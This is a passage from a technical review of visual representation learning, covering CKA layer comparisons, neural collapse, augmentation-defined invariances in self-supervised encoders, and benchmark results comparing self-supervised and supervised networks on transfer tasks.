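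To find out which layers differed, Kornblith and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA). Comparing two networks component by component would be pointless, since a rotation can change every component without affecting what a later layer can compute. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, therefore proposed comparing the relations between images. One passes the same n images through both networks and subtracts the mean of each component. For each network one then takes the dot product of every pair of images, which gives an n × n table of similarities. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors. If A and B are the centred feature matrices with one row per image, linear CKA equals

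‖BᵀA‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the two tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Rotating either representation, or rescaling it uniformly, leaves the value unchanged.

Suppose two networks represent four photographs: a car by day, a car by night, a dog by day and a dog by night. The first network stores only the class, as 1, 1, −1, −1. The second stores the class and, in a second component, the time of day, as 1, −1, 1, −1. If A and B are the matrices of the first and second networks' representations, then ‖BᵀA‖² is 16, ‖AᵀA‖ is 4 and ‖BᵀB‖ is about 5.66, so CKA is 16 / (4 × 5.66), or about 0.71. CKA is below 1 because the second network keeps a difference within each class that the first drops.

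In the study of nine objectives, most layers were very similar whatever the objective. Consistent differences began around block 13 of the network's 16 blocks. Random starting weights do not account for these differences, because two softmax networks with different starting weights resembled each other more in the late layers than a softmax network resembled one trained with another objective. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning changes the late layers most, which explains why fine-tuning evens out the scores.

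Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity between representations, to compare training with and without labels in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021). They trained three ResNet-50 networks with labels and three with SimCLR, a contrastive method, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The representations passed from block to block were similar through most of the network, although the changes that individual blocks made to them were not. The representations diverged sharply in the last group of three blocks. In the supervised networks, they quickly moved towards the pattern of similarities between images that the labels alone would give, while SimCLR's became less and less sensitive to the alterations it makes to images.

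Learning to ignore the alterations also made the classes easier to separate linearly, but learning the classes did not make the supervised networks ignore the alterations. Both kinds of network still specialised in their last layers, so label-free training also has losses. Grigg and colleagues tested only one contrastive method on one small dataset, and their absolute CKA values may be too high. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) explains that the standard estimate can be inflated, even for unrelated representations, when there are many more features than images. This was probably true here, because Grigg and colleagues flattened each layer into a single long vector and used 10,000 images. However, their separate comparison with the class labels also suggests that the networks specialise in the last layers.

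*Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account of how compression builds up across the layers of deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. If the inputs are nearly perpendicular and the weights meet certain conditions, each layer reduces the spread within classes, relative to the spread between them, by a roughly constant factor. If that factor were one half, three layers would leave an eighth of the relative spread. Experiments with nonlinear networks show a similar pattern. This would explain why it helps to train with a projection head, a few extra layers at the end that the user later discards. Those layers carry out the last steps of compression, so the features the user keeps are less compressed.

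### Newer networks and new classes

Transformers, which have replaced networks like ResNet-50 in many uses, can show neural collapse too. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) gives the theoretical result stated in its title. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), a small vision transformer trained on MNIST came close to collapse, but its within-class measure levelled off at 0.015 to 0.021 and did not reach the strict threshold of 0.01 within 800 epochs.

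In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) tested whether reducing collapse improves transfer. They divided each network into an encoder, where an added loss term keeps features spread out, and a projector, whose fixed weights encourage collapse. After training on 100 ImageNet classes, they fitted probes to both parts for eight other datasets. The projector transferred worse in every architecture. In VGG17, an older convolutional network, its average error was 66.4%, compared with 41.9% for the encoder. In a small vision transformer, the projector's error was 63.5% and the encoder's was 52.6%. However, the projector was better at detecting images that belonged to none of the training classes.

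Comparing two parts of the same network does not show that reducing collapse improves on ordinary training. For VGG17, the complete method lowered transfer error from 49.5% for an unmodified network to 41.9%. For the vision transformer, the error barely changed, from 52.7% to 52.6%, although the within-class measure more than doubled, from 2.5 to 5.8, which means much less collapse. The gain in VGG17 also depended on replacing batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics from a batch of images. With batch normalisation left in place, the error was 52.0%, worse than for the unmodified network. Vision transformers normally have no batch normalisation to replace, which may be why the method did not improve their transfer. Harun and colleagues did confirm that squared error transfers worse than cross-entropy, with errors almost 18 points higher. But their results for transformers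 give little reason to expect that less collapse will always improve transfer.

How much a new task suffers also depends on how it relates to the old one. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyse a two-layer network after a single training step in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*. With two training classes, the step makes the network sensitive to one direction, along which those classes differ. Two new classes on opposite sides of the dividing line move apart, and two on the same side move together. If an input has no component along that direction, training adds nothing to its features, and only the random initial weights distinguish it from other such inputs. In this model, a network that has learned to tell cars from dogs would push two makes of car together.

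The model is very simple, but experiments on full-sized problems were consistent with it. Networks usually grouped unseen classes better if they had trained on classes from the same domain, such as other birds when the unseen classes were birds. Adding training classes improved the grouping only if they were related to the unseen ones. A broad set of labels can therefore reduce what is lost if some of them depend on distinctions like those the later task needs.

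### Accuracy without full collapse

When a classifier assigns each example to the nearer of two class means, only the spread along the line joining the means affects its accuracy. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) divides the variance of a class along this line by the squared distance between the means. If the means are known exactly, the probability of mistaking a member of that class for the other is at most four times this ratio. With means 10 units apart and a standard deviation of 1 along the line, the ratio is 0.01 and the error is at most 4%. The features can vary by any amount perpendicular to the line, and that variation can encode other information, such as the colour of a car or the time of day.

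Luthra and colleagues found this pattern in four self-supervised methods. During training, the ratio along class-separating lines fell from 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.13, while total within-class spread decreased only modestly. They also trained encoders on artificial images that varied independently in colour, background, shape and size. The directions separating the values of one property became nearly perpendicular to those for the others, so a shape classifier could ignore colour without the encoder having to discard it.

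The extra variation is a disadvantage when labelled examples are scarce. A user must estimate each class mean from a few images, and spread in irrelevant directions makes the estimate less accurate. The error bound therefore also includes terms that grow with the total spread and shrink as the number of examples rises. This is consistent with the ImageNet relearning test, which used 40 images per class. The plain softmax features were the least separated of the nine and came last.

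## Which tasks can a representation learned without labels serve?

Self-supervised encoders keep variation that a classifier doesn't need, but they don't keep everything. Contrastive training teaches an encoder to produce matching vectors for two altered copies of the same photograph. If one copy is often black and white, the encoder can match the vectors only by leaving out colour. Its vectors are then of little use for sorting cars by colour, even though nobody specified a task during training. A representation is therefore task-agnostic only within some family of tasks, and the choice of alterations, or augmentations, largely determines that family.

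*An Analysis of Self-supervised Pre-training with Dependent Samples* (2026) gives a geometric version of this argument. Subtracting the features of an original image from those of an altered copy gives a direction that is assumed to be irrelevant under the augmentation. If the encoder keeps only the directions perpendicular to all such differences, a later task loses nothing as long as its answer doesn't depend on the discarded directions. The analysis covers methods that compare altered copies of an input, but not next-token prediction in language models, which is closer to supervised learning according to the paper.

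Augmentations can even replace labels in specifying which function an encoder should learn. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) examines whether an encoder trained only on augmented pairs can learn a function chosen in advance. For kernel models, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, the paper derives the augmentations that best lead to that function, up to a linear change that a linear probe can undo.

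### Equivalence classes and invariant tasks

In *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) describe the encoder that self-supervised training would ideally produce. They divide the possible inputs into equivalence classes, each containing all the inputs that the augmentations treat as interchangeable, such as a photograph and a cropped copy of it. A task is invariant if it gives every input in a class the same label, though several classes may share a label.

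Suppose the equivalence classes are cats, dogs, oranges and lemons. Telling animals from fruit is an invariant task, and so is telling all four classes apart. Telling a Siamese cat from a Persian is not, and neither is locating the cat in the picture. Some invariant tasks are ones nobody is likely to want, such as separating cats and lemons from dogs and oranges. There are seven ways to split four classes into two groups, and 2ᴷ⁻¹ − 1 ways to split K classes, which is 511 for ten classes.

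The finer the equivalence classes, the larger the family of invariant tasks. Without augmentation, each distinct image is its own class, so every task with fixed labels is invariant. If the classes instead coincide with the labels of a single classification problem, the family contains only that problem and coarser versions of it. Dubois and colleagues also show, under some simplifying assumptions, that minimising an idealised training loss produces the geometry of neural collapse, with one point per equivalence class instead of one per label. In this theory, a task-agnostic encoder differs from a task-specific one only in which inputs it merges.

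### Three conditions for an ideal encoder

An ideal encoder has to meet two demands. For every invariant task, some linear probe must classify all inputs correctly. And whatever the number of labelled examples, the worst probe that fits them must make as few mistakes as possible. Dubois and colleagues prove that an encoder meets both demands if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

- A linear probe can tell from the representation which equivalence class an input belongs to.
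- All members of an equivalence class have exactly the same representation.
- The representations span at least K − 1 dimensions, where K is the number of equivalence classes.

A probe needs fewer labelled examples when inputs of the same class share a representation. If all pictures of cats have the same vector, labelling one is enough for the probe to classify the rest. The probe could fit the labelled picture and still misclassify another if their vectors were different.

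An example with four classes illustrates why K − 1 dimensions are needed. Suppose the classes sit at the corners of a square, with cats and dogs on the left, oranges and lemons on the right, and cats and oranges at the top. A vertical line separates animals from fruit, a horizontal line separates cats and oranges from dogs and lemons, and a line across one corner isolates any single class. But no straight line separates cats and lemons from dogs and oranges, because each pair occupies opposite corners, as in the XOR problem with the two-bit code. With a third dimension, the four points can sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, where a flat plane can separate any group of corners from the rest. The K − 1 count matches the earlier 2ⁿ − 1 components for n bits, since n bits form 2ⁿ classes.

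Real augmentations produce far more classes than any vector has components, so no practical encoder satisfies the condition on dimensions. Dubois and colleagues treat this as a reason to use longer vectors. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they increased the representation from 512 to 2,048 numbers. A linear probe's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 47.6% with a contrastive method and from 45.5% to 47.9% with a self-distillation method. Probes with hidden layers gained less, as expected, because they can compute the missing combinations themselves.

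### The price of generality in labels

Suppose the K equivalence classes are equally common and a user labels n random examples. With an ideal encoder, the probe correctly labels every class that has at least one labeled example and, in the worst case, mislabels all the others. A given class has no labeled examples with probability (1 − 1/K)ⁿ, so this is also the expected error rate in the worst case.

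| Equivalence classes (K) | Worst-case error with 10 labels | Average number of labels needed to see every class |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 3 |
| 10 | 35% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 99% | about 7,500 |

Unequal classes can increase the error. If one of two classes makes up one input in eleven, ten labeled inputs will include none from that class 39% of the time, and the expected error is about 3.5%, compared with 0.1% when the classes are equal.

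The number of labelled examples needed depends on how many classes the encoder keeps apart, not on how many answers the task has. Telling animals from fruit has only two answers, but an encoder that separates cats, dogs, oranges and lemons still needs a labelled example of each. A narrower representation needs fewer labels because it drops distinctions that other tasks rely on. An encoder that merged cats with dogs and oranges with lemons would need only two examples, but it couldn't be used to tell cats from dogs.

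The formula overstates this drawback for real encoders because it allows for every grouping, however arbitrary. A real encoder usually places cats nearer to dogs than to lemons, so a probe that has seen only dogs and fruit will probably classify cats as animals. The probe benefits from an assumption about which tasks are likely, and that assumption again narrows the family of tasks. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that only some invariant tasks are meaningful, and that the best representation for those would differ from their ideal one.

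Their theory recommends the strongest augmentations that still preserve the labels, since these leave the fewest classes. To test this, they trained four encoders with augmentations at 25%, 50%, 100% and 200% of the standard strength. The encoders trained with stronger augmentations made better use of limited labels.

But whether an augmentation preserves the labels depends on the later task. *Representation learning from OCT images* (2026), a review of methods for analysing eye scans, warns that contrastive training may discard clinically relevant information if the augmentations alter it. A user who trains an encoder before choosing the task cannot check in advance whether the augmentations preserve the labels.

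Strong augmentations can also merge classes. A tight crop that shows only brown fur could come from a cat or a dog. If the crop is equivalent to both photographs, the photographs are equivalent to each other, so in the strict theory one ambiguous crop is enough to merge all cats with all dogs. In practice, contrastive encoders trained on tight crops still separate cats from dogs. Dubois and colleagues list this all-or-nothing treatment of augmentations as a limitation of their work. A more realistic theory has to measure how much of a task survives augmentation.

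### Captured posterior energy

*Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (Luthra, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a measure for tasks with two equally common labels, coded as Y = +1 and Y = −1. For an input x, the posterior score η(x) is the average label of inputs that look like x. If +1 means smiling and 90% of the people in photographs like x are smiling, η(x) is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The score contains all the information about the label in one image.

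A representation F with r components can reproduce part of this score as a weighted sum of the components. The captured posterior energy is the average squared size of that part:

B = E[(Πη)²],

where Πη is the weighted sum closest to η. B is 0 if no weighted sum of the components helps to predict the label, and 1 if one of them gives the label exactly. Luthra and colleagues use B as their measure of recoverability, which is how much of a task's answer one can obtain from a given representation.

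The formula becomes simpler if the representation is whitened, which means that its components have mean zero, have variance one and are uncorrelated with each other. B is then the sum of the squared correlations between the label and the components:

B = (E[Y·F₁])² + … + (E[Y·Fᵣ])².

B is also the R² of the best linear probe, because the label has variance one and the probe's average squared error is 1 − B. Recoverability is therefore the linear version of usable information, applied to labels that were not used to train the encoder. Rotating the representation, or applying any other invertible linear map to it, leaves B unchanged.

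### Why training keeps what is stable across views

To predict B from the training method, Luthra and colleagues analyse a simplified objective called W-MSE. Optimising it means finding r whitened functions whose values agree as closely as possible between two augmented views of each image. Without the whitening constraint, an encoder that gave every image the same vector would reach perfect agreement.

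The objective resembles canonical correlation analysis, an older statistical method that finds the most strongly correlated functions of two sets of measurements. In that method, both sets usually come with the problem, such as the sound of speech and the movements of the mouth. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) explains that self-supervised learning instead creates its two views through augmentation. Whatever the augmentation preserves acts as the common factor of the two views, and whatever it changes acts as private to one of them.

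The two-view operator T describes which functions survive the augmentations. It takes any function f of an image and returns its average value on other views of the same image:

(Tf)(x) = E[f(X₂) | X₁ = x],

where X₁ and X₂ are the two views. Let f be +1 for a visible smile and −1 otherwise. If the other views of a smiling face always show the smile, T leaves f unchanged. If they show a smile only as often as the views of any other face, Tf is zero everywhere.

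The modes of T are the functions ψ that it only shrinks by a constant factor, so Tψ = λψ. The factor λ lies between 0 and 1 and is the correlation between the mode's values on the two views, so it measures how stable the mode is. Each component of the encoder adds its own correlation between views to the objective. Because the components must be uncorrelated, the encoder can't raise the objective by repeating the most stable mode. The objective is highest when the encoder uses the r modes with the largest λ, or a rotation of them. B is then the sum of the squared correlations between the label and these r modes.

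As a simplified example with faces, suppose the properties in the table are independent and each is present in half of the images. Each view keeps a property with a certain probability and otherwise shows a random value. If each view keeps the smile with probability 0.9, the smiles in the two views have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the augmentation mirrors half of all views, the direction of the face has a λ of zero.

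| Function of the image | Chance that a view keeps it | Stability λ | Kept by 2 components | Kept by 3 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.9 | 0.81 | yes | yes |
| Glasses | 0.8 | 0.64 | yes | yes |
| Exactly one of smile and glasses | – | 0.81 × 0.64 = 0.52 | no | yes |
| Light or dark hair | 0.2 | 0.04 | no | no |
| Facing left or right | 0 | 0 | no | no |

With two components, the encoder stores the smile and the glasses. B for the task "exactly one of the two" is zero, as in the two-bit code, until a third component makes the answer linearly readable. The encoder stores hair colour only when it has a fourth component, and the objective never rewards it for recording which way the face points.

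Whitening also limits how many tasks a representation can serve at once. For a component with variance one, the squared correlations with mutually uncorrelated labels add up to at most 1, so the values of B for such tasks add up to at most r. For example, cats, dogs, oranges and lemons, if equally common, can be split evenly into pairs in three ways. These three splits are mutually uncorrelated, so a linear probe needs three components to predict all of them perfectly.

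*Contextures* (2025), Runtian Zhai's doctoral thesis, extends the same idea to other sources of training signal. It describes representation learning as recovering the leading functions of the association between an input and a context variable, such as a second view of the same image. Zhai finds that this association should be neither too strong nor too weak. If two views are almost identical, nearly every function is stable and the ranking hardly separates useful functions from useless ones. If they have almost nothing in common, hardly any function is stable. Zhai proves that learning the leading functions is optimal if one knows in advance that the task is compatible with the context, so this guarantee, too, holds only for a family of tasks.

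### From recoverability to accuracy with few labels

B also determines how well the two classes separate. In a whitened representation, the variance along every direction is one. Along the line that joins the two class means, the means lie at +√B and −√B. Their distance from the centre accounts for B of the variance, which leaves an average of 1 − B within the classes. The earlier ratio of variance along this line to squared distance between the means, now summed over both classes, is therefore

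2(1 − B) / (2√B)² = (1 − B) / (2B).

| B | Position of the class means | Typical spread within a class | (1 − B)/(2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | ±0.95 | 0.32 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | ±0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | ±0.32 | 0.95 | 4.5 |

At B = 0.9 the classes form two narrow clusters along this line, and at B = 0.1 they overlap almost completely. The other directions keep their full variance. With 100 components and B = 0.9, the same ratio computed over all directions is about 55, roughly a thousand times the value along the line.

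As before, that extra variation costs labels. For a classifier that assigns each input to the nearer class mean, estimated from m labelled examples per class, Luthra and colleagues prove that the expected error is at most

(1 − B) + (r − B)/m + (1 − B)/(1 − B + 2mB).

The term 1 − B accounts for the part of the task that the representation doesn't capture, and the other two terms account for errors in estimating the means. For B = 0.9, ten components and 100 examples per class, the bound is 0.1 + 0.091 + 0.0006, or about 19%. With only ten examples per class, the middle term is 0.91 and the bound guarantees nothing useful. The same happens with 100 examples if the representation has 100 components. In this theory, the number of labels needed depends on the number of components, as it did on the number of equivalence classes in the ideal case.

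The bound gives useful values on real data, at least for well-recovered tasks. For the label "male or female" in a set of face photographs, it guarantees an error of at most 49% with one example per class, 25% with five and 16% with 500, if one chooses the best number of components each time. The three earlier bounds in the comparison gave values above 200% even with 500 examples per class, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

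### Tests on forty facial attributes

These photographs come from CelebA, a set of about 200,000 images with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Luthra and colleagues trained two encoders on them without labels, one with W-MSE and the other with VICReg, which penalises correlated components instead of ruling them out. They also tested three encoders trained on ImageNet, one each with VICReg, Barlow Twins and I-JEPA. Barlow Twins also discourages redundant components, while I-JEPA predicts the features of hidden parts of an image.

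Recoverability varied widely between attributes. The best-recovered ones came close to B = 1 with a moderate number of components, while the average over all 40 remained lower. The trained encoders did better than untrained ones over a broad range of sizes. As the theory predicts, the error with few labels fell as B rose and never exceeded the bound.

The researchers also estimated B on one half of the training images and used it to predict the ratio of spread to distance on the other half. Predictions and measurements agreed over more than two orders of magnitude. This agreement gives the theory limited support, because the predicted ratio, (1 − B)/(2B), follows algebraically for any whitened representation, whatever its training. It shows that estimates of B carry over to new images, but provides little evidence about whether self-supervised training favours stable modes.

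In a more direct test of that claim, the researchers used unlabeled augmented pairs to estimate the most stable modes of each encoder's features, then checked how much of B these modes preserved. For the encoders trained on ImageNet, the median difference from the full representation was below 0.05, although the modes spanned only 763 of 2,048 dimensions for VICReg and 263 of 1,280 for I-JEPA. Task information was therefore concentrated in the stable part of the features. Close agreement was unsurprising for the two encoders trained on CelebA, because the retained modes covered nearly the whole space. However, the researchers searched for stable modes among features that the encoders had already learned, so the test can't show what training had removed from the images.

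I-JEPA also fits the theory less closely than the other methods, because it trains on hidden image regions and the test used pairs of cropped and recoloured images. Luthra and colleagues show that a simplified version of prediction-based training selects the same modes as W-MSE, but this version omits the slowly updated copy of the encoder that such methods rely on. Their main results assume unlimited data, perfect optimisation and whitened features, and cover only two-way tasks with equally common labels and views that are independent of each other given the original image. They name finite data, imperfect optimisation, tasks with more than two classes and other relations between views as open problems.

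### When two tasks need opposite invariances

The theory predicts that changing the augmentations will change which tasks a representation serves. In *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, Ericsson, Gouk and their co-workers (2021) trained three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with MoCo-v2, a contrastive method, and changed only the augmentations. The Spatial network was trained with random crops and mirror images. The Appearance network was trained with changes in colour, conversion to black and white, and blur. The Default network was trained with all of these, as is standard practice.

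Invariance was measured by comparing the features of an image before and after a change. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the standardised feature vector kept its direction. After rotations, the average similarity was 0.70 for the Spatial network, 0.45 for Default and 0.09 for Appearance. After changes of hue, the order reversed, with 0.42 for Spatial, 0.93 for Default and 0.99 for Appearance. None of the networks had trained on rotated images, so invariance to crops and mirroring extended to rotation, a related change.

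The correspondence also extended to changes in the real world. The similarity between photographs of the same object from different angles was 0.88 for the Spatial network and 0.64 for Appearance. When the colour of the light on textured surfaces changed, it was 0.78 for Spatial and 0.99 for Appearance. But when a spotlight moved around an object in a dark room, the Spatial network was the most stable of the three, probably because the light reveals different parts of the object, much as a crop does.

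If an encoder ignores a property, its features should predict that property poorly. The researchers tested this with a nonlinear probe on computer-generated images of objects with known positions, rotations and colours. The Spatial network's features predicted the object's colour with an R² of 0.93 and its rotation about one axis with 0.67, compared with 0.56 and 0.84 for the Appearance network. The gap was largest for the spotlight's colour, where Spatial scored 0.91 and Appearance 0.22. Neither network had lost all information about the changes it was trained to ignore, so invariance in practice is a matter of degree.

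In the next experiment, the researchers froze the networks and fitted linear models to their features to perform ordinary tasks. The table gives accuracy for the three recognition datasets (small images of ten kinds of object, photographs in 101 categories, and pictures of flowers). For the other datasets, it gives the R² of the predicted positions of body joints or of points on a face, such as the corners of the eyes.

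| Features | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-101 | Flowers | Face points (300W) | Face points (CelebA) | Body joints (Leeds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Spatial | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Appearance | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Default | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Spatial and Appearance | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
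| Three Default networks | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Default, Spatial and Appearance | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.33 |

Recognizing objects and locating points on a face require opposite properties in an encoder. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after mirroring or cropping, but the same changes move the position of an eye in a picture of a face. An encoder that gives both views the same vector therefore loses the eye's position. Consistent with this, the Spatial network scored 0.17 on 300W, below even an untrained network, while Default scored 0.47 and Appearance 0.68.

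The other position tasks support this less strongly. On CelebA, Appearance was only slightly ahead of Default. On the body joints, Default scored higher than either specialised network, but the differences were at most about two standard deviations across the test splits.

The Appearance network scored 0.20 on flowers, no better than an untrained network. The lack of crops in its training is a more likely cause than the loss of colour information, because the Default network had also learned to ignore changes of colour and it scored 0.83. Two recoloured copies of a picture have the same layout, so a network can match them by the arrangement of light and dark areas without learning anything about flowers. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* points out that crops encourage invariance to objects being partly hidden, but harm tasks that require invariance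 to viewpoint or to differences within a category.

The researchers found the same trade-off beyond MoCo-v2, in published networks trained with BYOL, SwAV, Barlow Twins and DINO, four other self-supervised methods that match augmented views. All of them fell between the Spatial and Appearance networks in both kinds of invariance. They recognised objects better than either specialised network but did worse than Appearance on the position tasks. Ericsson and Gouk conclude that the field has tuned its standard augmentations to recognition benchmarks.

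Joining the feature vectors of several networks reduces the trade-off. The combination of Default, Spatial and Appearance had the best average over the six tasks, 0.71 compared with 0.67 for Default alone. Part of this gain comes from size, since three Default networks from different training runs scored 0.69 when joined. Combining different invariances helped most clearly on 300W, where the mixed combination scored 0.65 and the three Default networks scored 0.52.

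The longer vector can also hurt performance. On flowers, where the linear model had only 20 training images per class, the Spatial features alone scored 0.74, but adding the Appearance features lowered this to 0.68. The added features can't have removed any information, but they probably gave the model more irrelevant directions to fit. This would match the prediction of both theories that a representation serving a wider family of tasks needs more labels.

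## How do self-supervised representations compare with task-trained ones?

Training with labels gives a better encoder for some later tasks and some ways of using the encoder, but not for all. *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) compared a network trained on ImageNet labels with 13 trained on the same images without labels. One of the 13, DeepCluster-v2, groups images into clusters and learns to predict each image's cluster. The table gives accuracies in per cent for recognising models of aircraft and cars.

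| Test | Aircraft, trained with labels | Aircraft, DeepCluster-v2 | Cars, trained with labels | Cars, DeepCluster-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, full training set | 43.6 | 54.5 | 44.9 | 58.6 |
| Nearest class mean, 20 images per class | 68.9 | 54.7 | 82.7 | 69.5 |
| Fine-tuning, full training set | 83.5 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 87.3 |

The label-free network wins both comparisons with a linear probe and loses both when there are only 20 images per class. After fine-tuning, each network wins once. (The test with 20 images involves only five classes at a time, so its figures are not comparable with the other rows.)

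Class separation probably explains part of the reversal. Compact classes need fewer labelled examples, while a linear probe trained on thousands of examples can filter out the extra variation in less compact ones. The supervised network led on eight of the ten few-shot datasets that resemble ImageNet. On four datasets that resemble ImageNet less, including satellite images and diseased crops, several self-supervised networks outperformed the supervised one even with few labels.

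### How the test affects the ranking

A nearest-neighbour test gives a new image the most common label among the labelled images with the most similar features. It involves no training, so an encoder does well only if distances between its vectors follow the categories. A component with a large range can dominate those distances even if it is irrelevant to the task. A linear probe can learn weights that correct for this, so any linearly readable information about the categories can raise an encoder's score. Few-shot tests use only a handful of labels per class, or 1% or 10% of a training set, and encoders with little irrelevant variation tend to do better on them.

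Some tasks need an answer for every part of an image, such as which pixels belong to the road. For these tasks, researchers train a task head, a small network that takes the frozen features of each image patch as input. Encoders that preserve position score better this way, although a larger head can compensate for information that the encoder left implicit. Full fine-tuning can compensate for much more, so it mainly measures how good a starting point the encoder is for further training.

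Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) ranked 26 self-supervised encoders by each of these tests in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*. On ImageNet, linear probing and nearest neighbours gave almost identical rankings (correlation 0.99) once the features were put on a common scale. Without that step, some encoders scored much lower, especially those trained by masked reconstruction. The ranking after full fine-tuning agreed least with the others, with an average correlation of 0.79.

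Marks and colleagues also asked which ImageNet result best predicts how the encoders rank on eleven other datasets. The linear probe was the best predictor on average, with a correlation of 0.85. But fine-tuning on a small part of ImageNet better predicted how well the encoders would do after fine-tuning on a new dataset. One likely reason is that the new datasets were smaller than ImageNet, so fine-tuning on them took about as many training steps as fine-tuning on the small part of ImageNet.

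Developers choose their own tests, and the choice can favour their method. According to *Know Your Self-supervised Learning* (2023), a survey, most developers of methods that compare images or views report linear probes, while most developers of methods that reconstruct images report fine-tuning. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) traces the return of fine-tuning as the main measure to the masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by reconstructing masked parts of images. Its developers argued that linear probes do not predict results after fine-tuning and miss strong but nonlinear features. MAE benefits greatly from the change of test, as a large version classifies about 75% of ImageNet images correctly with a linear probe and more than 85% after fine-tuning.

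Both positions are defensible because they concern different uses. Someone who wants to compute features once and reuse them for many tasks needs to know how well the frozen features perform. Fine-tuning is an option for someone with a single task, plenty of labels and enough computing power.

### The first large comparisons

Ericsson and colleagues compared 13 self-supervised networks with a supervised one on 40 tasks. All were ResNet-50s trained on the same 1.28 million images, although for different lengths of time and with different augmentations. With a linear probe, the supervised network averaged 73.8% over eleven recognition datasets, and DeepCluster-v2, one of the self-supervised networks, averaged 78.9%. After fine-tuning, the gap shrank to one point, with the supervised network at 84.6% and DeepCluster-v2 at 85.6%.

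A network's accuracy on ImageNet predicted its accuracy on similar recognition datasets well. It predicted performance less well on object detection and on estimating the orientation of surfaces, and barely at all on semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a category. PCL-v1, a clustering method, had the lowest average with a linear probe but came first in segmentation. ImageNet accuracy also had no relation to accuracy on photographs of skin lesions.

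In *Contrasting Contrastive Self-Supervised Representation Learning Models*, Kotar, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) tested 30 encoders on 20 tasks in more than 700 experiments, all with frozen features. They divided the tasks into semantic ones, which require identifying what something is, and structural ones, such as counting objects or estimating depth. ImageNet accuracy correlated with accuracy on other tasks that require naming what a picture shows. The correlation was weaker for the remaining tasks and negative for some, such as estimating a camera's own movement through a simulated house. Of two of the strongest methods at the time, SwAV was generally better at classifying whole images, and MoCo-v2 at tasks that require a prediction for each pixel.

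On 17 of the 20 tasks, some self-supervised encoder beat the network trained on ImageNet labels. This count overstates the advantage, because it compares the best of many encoders on each task with a single supervised network. The three exceptions were ImageNet itself, a newer set of test images for it, and the pets dataset, most of whose breeds are ImageNet classes. Ericsson and colleagues likewise found that, with a linear probe, the supervised network won only on ImageNet and pets. Labels therefore helped most when the later task used nearly the same categories. But self-supervision doesn't always help much on images unlike ImageNet's. *A Study of the Generalizability of Self-Supervised Representations* (Tendle and Hasan, 2021) found it only slightly better than supervised training for photographs from wildlife cameras.

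### Seven objectives under equal conditions

A comparison of encoders isolates the effect of their training objectives only if the data, network, computation and tuning effort are equal. Published encoders rarely meet this condition. The original network for DINOv2, the self-distillation method that preceded DINOv3, has 1.1 billion parameters and trained on 142 million images. A typical MAE has 304 million parameters and trained on 1.28 million images. Each training run processed about two billion images, counting repeats, so DINOv2 used each image about 14 times and MAE about 1,600 times.

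Englert and Dubbelman (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*, removed most of these differences. They trained the same vision transformer with seven objectives, each for 80,000 updates on the same videos of human actions. One objective was DINOv2. The other six were single-frame and eight-frame versions of MAE, the feature prediction of I-JEPA and V-JEPA, and diffusion, which removes noise added to an image. The researchers then froze the encoders and trained small task heads.

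| Objective | ImageNet (%) | Segmentation, ADE20K (%) | Depth error, NYUv2 | Actions, K700 (%) | Actions, SSV2 (%) | Camera rotation (%) | Point tracking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 62.2 | 25.0 | 0.97 | 59.8 | 49.5 | 45.2 | 66.0 |
| JEPA, frames | 48.3 | 14.3 | 1.11 | 55.2 | 48.4 | 39.0 | 66.4 |
| JEPA, clips | 39.8 | 6.8 | 1.23 | 47.5 | 45.4 | 83.8 | 64.9 |
| MAE, frames | 42.7 | 10.2 | 1.20 | 53.4 | 47.8 | 86.2 | 70.3 |
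| MAE, clips | 23.6 | 4.4 | 1.21 | 52.8 | 51.3 | 90.7 | 71.4 |
| Diffusion, frames | 25.0 | 3.7 | 1.26 | 40.4 | 36.7 | 84.7 | 67.9 |
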